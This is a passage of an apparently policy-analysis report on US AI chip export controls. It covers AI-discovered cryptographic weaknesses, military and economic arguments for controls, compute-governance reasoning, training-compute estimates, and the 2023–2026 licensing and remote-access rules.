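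HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's grid until the model did. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. That removed much of HAWK's appeal, and its designers withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it yet, so no real system was at risk.

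*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies later told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research, according to a New York Times story summarised in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). It also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

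It is unclear whether all the companies paused, and the NSA has since disputed the reports, as Barrett (2026) noted in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards. They did not announce a pause. They will keep their methods secret and move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

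Code-breaking makes a better case for chip controls than the espionage campaign does, because the companies described computing power as the obstacle to getting a result. It also fits Ding and Dafoe's formula closely. Finding a secret weakness in a widely used code gives the finder a large advantage over everyone else, but almost all of that advantage disappears once the weakness is published, since anyone can then exploit it or switch to a safer code.

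Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues for continuing to look for weaknesses and disclosing them carefully, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, they may learn of a flaw only after someone else has used it. The joint statement made a similar point, that "American labs are not the only research labs".

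Matthew Green, another cryptographer, had welcomed the HAWK result in July for a related reason. The world is replacing its older codes anyway, so it helps to find flaws in the new ones before everyone depends on them. Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", provided that AI does not undermine all of the hard problems that codes rely on (quoted in Willison, 2026).

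Which side is right depends largely on how far behind the rivals are. If a Chinese laboratory would find the same weakness within months, a pause wastes time that defenders need to change their systems. If it would take the laboratory many years, secrecy gives defenders longer, and publishing the method would hand it to attackers while most of the internet still used the old codes.

### Drones and robots

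The second of the four arguments is about machines that act without a human operator. Its proponents say that uncrewed weapons increasingly decide battles, and that the side with better software gets more out of them. Developers train that software in data centres full of AI chips, so they expect a country without enough of these chips to field worse drones and robots.

The war in Ukraine supports the first step. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, uncrewed systems are used throughout the battlefield, and both sides devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. Chinese military writers expect the trend to go further. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a September 2025 article in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper described the future of air warfare as "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized aerial combat", with uncrewed systems leading clusters of other weapons.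 The article is evidence of the Chinese military's aims, but not much evidence of its ability to achieve them.

Chip controls are hard to apply to drones, because a drone has to run a model but not train one. An Nvidia H200 draws up to 700 watts, several times what a small camera drone uses to hover, so drones carry small, light processors of the kind found in phones, cars and security cameras. The American controls deliberately leave chips below certain performance thresholds on sale, as CSIS explains. Extending them to every chip that could steer a drone would restrict much of consumer electronics and repeat the mistake made with machine tools in the 1980s.

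Recognising vehicles in a video is also a narrow task, and developers can train a model to do it with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model takes. The controls therefore hardly affect either the training or the onboard chip for a cheap drone that follows a target in its last few hundred metres of flight.

AI chips could matter more for harder tasks. Developers can train robots in simulation, which takes a lot of computing power if the simulated world is detailed. They can also use a large model to label footage from the front and then train a small model that fits on a drone. Where both sides adapt within weeks, a military that can retrain its software faster has an advantage, and so may one that can coordinate hundreds of machines at once. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much computing power such work takes.

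Better software may also matter less than the number of weapons a country can field. The U.S. Intelligence Community expects future wars to require a balance between quality and quantity, and it describes cheap weapons "whose sheer numbers make up for their lack of sophistication". A country that can build a million adequate drones may beat one that builds ten thousand excellent ones, so manufacturing capacity may matter more than computing power.

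### Factories

In a long war, both sides use up their stocks of weapons. Expensive, advanced arms "cannot be continually replenished at scale", according to the same threat assessment. The outcome therefore depends partly on who can manufacture more. If AI raises industrial output, it also raises military capacity, even if soldiers never use it. US law reflects a version of this idea. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Bureau of Industry and Security cites, national security requires American leadership in manufacturing as well as in science and engineering.

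There is less direct evidence that AI raises output than there is for the claims about cyber operations. For example, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google, described an AI system that arranged a chip's components in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers did. Google used the system for its own AI chips. Outside researchers later questioned whether it beat existing software, and Google rejected their criticism. If such methods do work well, AI helps to produce the chips that run AI, so an early lead in AI also brings an advantage in hardware.

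Manufacturing has bottlenecks other than AI, however. According to Manufacturing USA's *Tech Edge*, China made progress in AI in 2025 despite its shortage of chips and achieved breakthroughs in robotics, but it still couldn't produce a certified jet engine or compete in the best machine tools. A better language model doesn't supply the accumulated skill that making jet engines requires, at least not quickly. An American lead in models also wouldn't give the United States the factories it would need to make drones in very large numbers.

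The manufacturing argument can also justify restricting nearly anything that makes a rival richer, as with the bicycles and typewriters of the 1950s. BIS has presented its controls as narrow, aimed at military modernisation and surveillance without undue interference in commercial trade. But if ordinary industrial output counts as military capacity, a chip in a Chinese car factory is as much a concern as one in a weapons laboratory. Anyone who relies on this argument therefore has to explain where the restrictions should stop.

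### A lead that compounds

The fourth argument is the most ambitious because it implies that even a small lead matters. AI systems can increasingly do research, including research on AI, so better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. Eventually the gap could become large enough for the leader to defeat or coerce everyone else.

In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei said a primary concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and use them to achieve "permanent military superiority". He argued that refusing to sell chips to China is the most direct way to prevent this, because China can't make enough good ones itself. At a 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that "who gets to the most capable AI first does really matter" and compared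 the contest to the nuclear race.

A six-month lead can produce a widening gap in ability if better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability in 12 months, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. After 12 months the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. After 18 months it is twice as capable, and after 22 and a half months almost five times.

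The result depends entirely on the doublings getting faster. If every doubling took 12 months, the leader would stay 1.4 times ahead indefinitely. If each took twice as long as the last, because the easy ideas had run out, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 after three years. The lead therefore grows only if AI speeds up research by more than the increasing difficulty slows it. Even then, something must eventually slow the process, since the first version of the example would give infinite ability after 24 months.

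The cryptography results offer some evidence on both sides. They show that a model can do original research at the level of leading experts. But the second attack that Anthropic published in July, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, took the model a week to discover and two researchers nearly a month to verify. If people must check each step, the whole process can't go much faster than they can check. Computers can do some of the checking. An attack like the one on HAWK is easy to test by running it, as Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), and software can verify a formal proof. Green added that a human expert often still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

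AI research also requires experiments, which use chips. This need slows the compounding, because even a thousand automated researchers would achieve little without chips for their experiments. It also strengthens the case for chip controls, if the compounding happens at all. Of the four arguments, this one depends most directly on large quantities of advanced chips.

Its weakest step is the assumption that the leader's gains stay with the leader. Amodei concedes that distillation can bring Chinese models "to within a few months of the US frontier", though not past it. A rival that can keep copying each new model at a fraction of the cost doesn't fall further behind like the one in the example. Amodei therefore wants action against large-scale distillation as well as the chip controls.

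The claim that the advantage would be permanent needs a separate argument. In the example, the rival still reaches every level six months after the leader. The advantage becomes permanent only if the leader uses those six months to stop the rival from catching up, by force or by threats. A rival with nuclear weapons could deter that unless AI also allowed the leader to disable those weapons. The rival might also act first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that states would sabotage a competitor's AI projects before letting it gain such dominance.

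### Ding's case for spreading the technology

Jeffrey Ding, who devised the strategic-goods formula with Dafoe, developed the main alternative to this view. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a great power gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first.

Ding thinks the benefits of technologies such as electricity and computing arrive over decades, in many industries at once, and go to the country that adopts the technology most thoroughly. He disagrees with the more familiar view that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting the profits while that industry is young. In his account, a country most needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular trades, and a few brilliant laboratories matter less.

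The late nineteenth century is one of Ding's main cases. Germany led the world in chemistry, and the United States was not yet a scientific leader. But American industry spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many kinds of manufacturing, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economy. A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this partly to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

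The theory implies that a lead of a few months in the best AI model matters much less than how widely a country uses AI. If so, the United States could keep the best models and still lose ground. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that China is driving the adoption of AI "at scale", at home and abroad. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* makes a similar claim about armed forces and predicts that the fastest military will win.

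Ding's evidence comes from a small number of historical cases, each with other causes as well. AI may also spread differently from the earlier technologies. People took decades to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can do some of the adapting itself. The GTG-1002 hackers, for example, put a general-purpose coding agent to military use with little more than standard tools and some software to coordinate them. If AI can replace many of the engineers who used to spread a technology, adoption will be faster and a lead in the models themselves will be worth more.

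The theory applies well to manufacturing and logistics, where the gains come from millions of small improvements, but badly to code-breaking, where a single team's discovery can matter immediately.

Ding's view is usually taken as a reason to worry less about denying chips to China and more about training people at home, but it doesn't rule out controls. A country needs chips to run AI throughout its economy as well as to train it, so a severe enough shortage could slow China's adoption of AI, the source of the largest gains in Ding's theory. To cause such a shortage, the United States would have to restrict the chips that run everyday models as well as those that train the largest ones, and most of the harm would fall on Chinese hospitals, banks and factories with no part in the military.

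## Why do governments control computing power rather than data, algorithms or people?

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. A government that wants to hold back a rival could try to restrict any of these, but in practice it turns to computing power first. Chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, and few suppliers make them, while anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry and colleagues, makes this argument about governing AI in general, including safety rules for a country's own companies.

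### The four properties

Computing power is detectable, meaning that outsiders can find it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is about as much as 20,000 American homes. It needs a large building, a power connection and permits, and satellites can photograph the site. An owner could still hide a data centre underground or inside a factory. Photographs also don't show what the chips are computing, so an inspector would need the owner's records.

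Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds it can keep others from using it. To use a chip, a person must own it or rent time on it, and the owner can always disconnect a customer. A chip busy with one job can't do another. Algorithms are different because anyone who reads a published method can pass it on with almost no effort. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

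Officials can measure computing power by counting chips and looking up their speed, so a legislature can write a numerical threshold into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A researcher's skill has no such unit. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

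The last property is that supply is concentrated. One company makes the key lithography machines and another dominates the manufacturing of AI chips, so a few governments can regulate almost the whole supply through a handful of companies.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
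| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some depend on circumstances. For example, the ability to exclude others from a trained model is rated "medium", which fits a closed model, but "low" would be more accurate once a developer publishes the weights.

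Governments have some control over people. They grant and refuse visas, and the American deemed-export rule restricts what a company may show a foreign engineer. Civil liberties limit how far a democracy can go beyond that. Researchers also make their own choices. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after its employees protested.

### From computing power to ability

Controlling chips would achieve little if a developer could build an equally good model with very few of them. The main evidence against that comes from scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training models of many sizes and comparing their errors. In simplified form:

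Error = E + A × C^(−b)

Here C is the number of operations in training, and E is the error that remains however long the training lasts. Researchers estimate the constants A and b from experiments. If b is 0.05, ten times as many operations remove about 11 per cent of the error above E, and removing another 11 per cent of what is left takes another tenfold increase. Reducing error this way therefore takes enormous numbers of chips. The computation behind notable AI systems grew 350 million times in thirteen years, by the count Sastry and colleagues use. Chip performance per dollar rose much more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

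Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, which is only loosely related to any particular skill. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead used test results from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of training computation from those of release date and developer. Ten times as much computation raised a score of 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, to about 69 per cent. For the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to computing power.

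The link between computing power and scores is much weaker below the frontier. Across all 809 models, computing power explained only about a third of the differences in scores, and two models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. The sample also ends before most of today's reasoning systems appeared. The study therefore supports using chip controls to keep a rival from building the best model, but not from building a good one.

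### How many chips does a training run take?

A standard rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

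A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.46 × 10^19 a day. The run would then take about 347,000 chip-days, so 10,000 chips would finish it in about 35 days.

The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H800, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that speed, the run would last 35 days and cost between $12.5 million and $25 million at rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those prices come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which assumes 15 to 35 per cent of maximum speed for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies. At 25 per cent, the run would last 56 days.

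That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs, partly because the example is small. The largest training run in an overview by Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some forty times as many as the example. The final training run is also only a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12 and 23 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest went on experiments. A company that already knows which ideas work can skip some of these, but data from three companies are not enough to show how much it saves.

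Ten thousand chips is also a small number by industry standards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. To prevent a run like the one in the example, a government would have to keep its rival below 10,000 usable chips, which is much harder than keeping it below a million.

### What better algorithms do to the figure

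Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. If it triples, the model in the example needs 4 × 10^24 operations, or about 116,000 chip-days. Ten thousand chips could train it in under 12 days, and 3,333 chips could do so in 35. The model would be as capable as before but would fall below the EU's threshold. Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

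Repeated gains quickly reduce the number of chips needed to train the same model. The table gives that number for a 35-day training run, starting from 10,000 chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 3 times | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 50 times | 200 | 4 | Fewer than 1 |

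Researchers disagree about which row is right. The best-known estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports this estimate, which equals a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of 6 times a year, but its results for different families of models range from no gain to 50 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how one averages the data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives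 a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The range is so wide because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, and some of the trend lines are based on a handful of models. The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's measures catching up, meaning how little computation a developer needs to reach an ability that another developer already has. This is the relevant quantity for export controls, and it may well be larger than the gain at the frontier, because a follower can learn from the leader's model.

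A rival short of chips may not benefit fully from these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more computation small models needed when known improvements were removed one at a time. Combined with estimates from other research, these measurements accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Much of the difference came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It saves more computation in larger training runs, so developers with the most chips would benefit most from it.

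However, the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that their conclusions depend on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the recent progress may come from better training data, which the experiments did not test. If so, data matter more than the case for controlling chips suggests, but they are still hard to withhold because a developer can generate them with another model.

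Chips also deliver about 1.3 times more computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An export control can deny a rival this gain, but not the gains from published research.

### Many sites, and many users

Computing power is harder to detect if developers can spread a training run over many places. The chips that train a model usually sit together because they exchange results constantly, but newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer. The chips training one model, INTELLECT-1, combined their results only once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents in this way. Ansari also cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as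 58 separate runs of 10^22. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced training runs.

Splitting a training run across smaller clusters does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so it weakens rules that depend on spotting large clusters more than it weakens a ban on selling chips. It undermines a ban mainly if the rival can pool chips obtained in small lots, or rent them from several cloud companies at once. The sceptic Milton Mueller goes further, arguing, in Ansari's summary, that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

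Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Limits on training therefore don't stop a rival that already has the weights from using the model. Reasoning systems make this problem worse because part of their ability comes from computation after training.

Running models also takes up a large part of the industry's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on it in 2025, against $4.1 billion on research and training. Demand is growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Running models makes computing power harder to quantify, because it depends more than training does on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity measured in operations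 alone grew only 2.6 times, so counting only operations would have missed much of the increase.

But the shift strengthens chip controls in one respect, because a chip shortage limits how widely a rival can use even a model it downloaded for free.

### The closing window

Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments could still stop AI development if they decided it was too dangerous. They would have to cap the size of training runs, move chips into monitored data centres and check that other countries did the same. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make this harder and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is continued algorithmic progress, for which Barnett cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year. If a single consumer graphics card could one day train a dangerous model, controlling computing power would no longer work. Another is the creation of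 a dangerous model, because no government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett does not say when the window will close. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it, so the window might close without governments noticing. Barnett wants them to act early by tracking chips and keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries. The argument is reasonable if these steps are cheap. Barnett expects them to be, but does not estimate the cost. The plan also requires the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres, and a policy of holding China back could make those inspections harder to negotiate.

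Ansari gives dates for the narrower question of how long chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for a few governments to dictate what goes into new chips. The pessimistic scenario is until about 2032 and the optimistic one until about 2036. Both dates are scenarios, not the output of a model, so they are only a rough guide. Monitoring devices built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work had begun in 2026, it would finish between about 2032 and 2034.

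### Delay or denial

If algorithms keep improving, chip controls can delay a rival but can't permanently deny it a given ability. A simple formula gives the length of the delay:

Delay in years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

The shortfall is the computation the leader used divided by the computation the rival can gather. For a tenfold shortfall, the delay is 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, one year if it rises tenfold and seven months if it rises fiftyfold. These figures hold if the rival's stock of chips stays the same and new algorithms reach it immediately. More chips or distillation would shorten the delay, and secrecy about algorithms would lengthen it.

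Computation for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the leader's model a year later would use fifty times the computation the rival can gather, and the rival would need 3.6 years to match it at a threefold annual gain, or 1.7 years at a tenfold one. A rival with a fixed stock of chips would keep reaching old levels of ability while falling further behind the newest models.

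The history of released models fits this pattern. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the computation that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fiftyfold, while the computation used to train the best models rose almost 5,000-fold. But actual delays can be much shorter than those in the example. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

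How useful a delay is depends on the danger. If governments fear that a rival will gain a military lead, keeping it a year behind helps for as long as the gap lasts. If they fear a particular ability, such as finding flaws in the software that runs banks and hospitals, a delay helps only if people repair the software before the rival gains that ability.

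## What do the chip controls restrict, and can they be enforced?

The American rules restrict an AI chip by its speed, its destination and the company that will use it. For years they left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could legally rent one in another country. A rule of 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. The rules are hard to enforce because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, and the available estimates suggest that large numbers have reached China anyway.

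### How the rules score a chip

The first broad limit, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its speed score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for the Chinese market that exchanged data at 400. One of them, the H800, did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and needed no licence.

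The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rule in October 2023, with effect from 17 November. It dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If TPP differs between number formats, the highest value counts. The rules exclude the higher 8-bit speed that Nvidia also advertises for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations a second, which assumes that half the numbers in certain grids are zeros the chip can skip.

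TPP alone would leave an obvious way out. A company could sell small chips that each scored below 4,800, and the buyer could wire more of them together. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

Only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. A 200-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 8, which is high enough that the rules treat it like a much larger chip.

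The strictest category covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The table applies these measures to three Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications and approximate processor areas.

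| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, trillions | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Processor area, mm² | 814 | 814 | About 1,600 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | About 22.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Category under the 2023 thresholds | Neither | Strictest | Strictest |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip falls just short of both thresholds. Four trillion more operations a second would have put it in the second category.

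The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which doesn't measure how fast a chip can read from memory. To generate each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 50 billion parameters stored in 8 bits takes up 50 gigabytes, so an H20 can read it 80 times a second and an H200 96 times. For a single user, the H200 is only about 1.2 times as fast, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high. The H200's advantage grows when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. But a TPP limit still hurts a country that mainly wants to run models much less than one that wants to train them.

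Nvidia could export its H20 chip without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one because of the chip's memory and connection speeds. In August the government agreed to issue licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world and covered the weights of certain closed models. For most countries in the middle tier, it set a ceiling of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Bureau never enforced the rule, though it formally remained in the regulations until November 2026.

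The next change loosened the controls on China. Officials had reviewed applications to sell advanced chips there under a "presumption of denial", meaning they expected to refuse. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 exceeds both limits. The limit on memory bandwidth partly fixes the weakness that the H20 had exposed.

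An exporter may sell to a Chinese buyer only if the chip is already on sale in the United States and the order does not make American customers wait longer. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must test a sample from each shipment, so that nobody can pass off a faster chip as an H200.

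BIS wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The half-share limit restricts sales to China only relative to American sales and sets no fixed maximum. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, fifty times as many as the 10,000 chips in the training example above. BIS can refuse any licence, so the number that reaches China depends mostly on officials' decisions and on whether Beijing lets its companies buy.

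President Trump also imposed a 25 per cent tariff in January 2026 on H200-class chips entering the United States, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the testing condition requires those bound for China to pass through the United States first, where they incur the tariff. This lets the government collect money from the sales without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

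The January rule kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would normally refuse one for its subsidiary in Singapore. It's hard to see how this protects the United States, which has more influence over a data centre in Singapore than over one in Shanghai.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

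Some exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence to sell to such subsidiaries. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved it into a new section on worldwide licensing, which BIS then announced it would not enforce. BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to settle the question. The trade law article *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, wherever the chips are going, an exporter still needs a licence to send those in the strictest category to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

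The regulations list the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, and the rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The guidance prevented Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, but they could still rent chips from someone else.

### Renting chips

Renting was legal because BIS did not consider it an export. It said so in a 2009 opinion on supplying computing power over the internet and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The customer received the results of a calculation, and no controlled item crossed a border.

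The new rule leaves most of that interpretation in place and restricts the hardware instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking and has to check who owns the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly.

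"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS calculates the total by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. The limit therefore allows up to 757 H200s or 333 B200s. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 757 H200s would take about 15 months to finish a run that took 10,000 chips 35 days. Those 757 chips could hold 75 copies of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model, at four bits per weight. So the rule makes it very hard to train a leading model on rented chips in one place, but Chinese companies can still run models abroad on a modest scale.

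A developer might try to avoid the licence requirement by renting 750 chips at each of fourteen sites, but the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked, including through digital links, to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A training run across fourteen sites would probably link them. But if fourteen unrelated companies own the sites, each may know only about its own 750 chips and not realise that it needs a licence.

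The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents a significant share to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips don't move. Foreign-made products with a small enough share of controlled American parts are normally exempt from US rules, but Morrison Foerster notes that suppliers can't rely on that exemption here. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

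Shops and social media companies can still rent chips for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat as advanced models, which could help a rival with weapons, espionage or disinformation. This sensibly keeps the rule narrow, but it is hard to police because the same chips can train a language model, and large Chinese internet companies do both kinds of work.

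The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The exemption makes supervision easier, because American courts have jurisdiction over American companies, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

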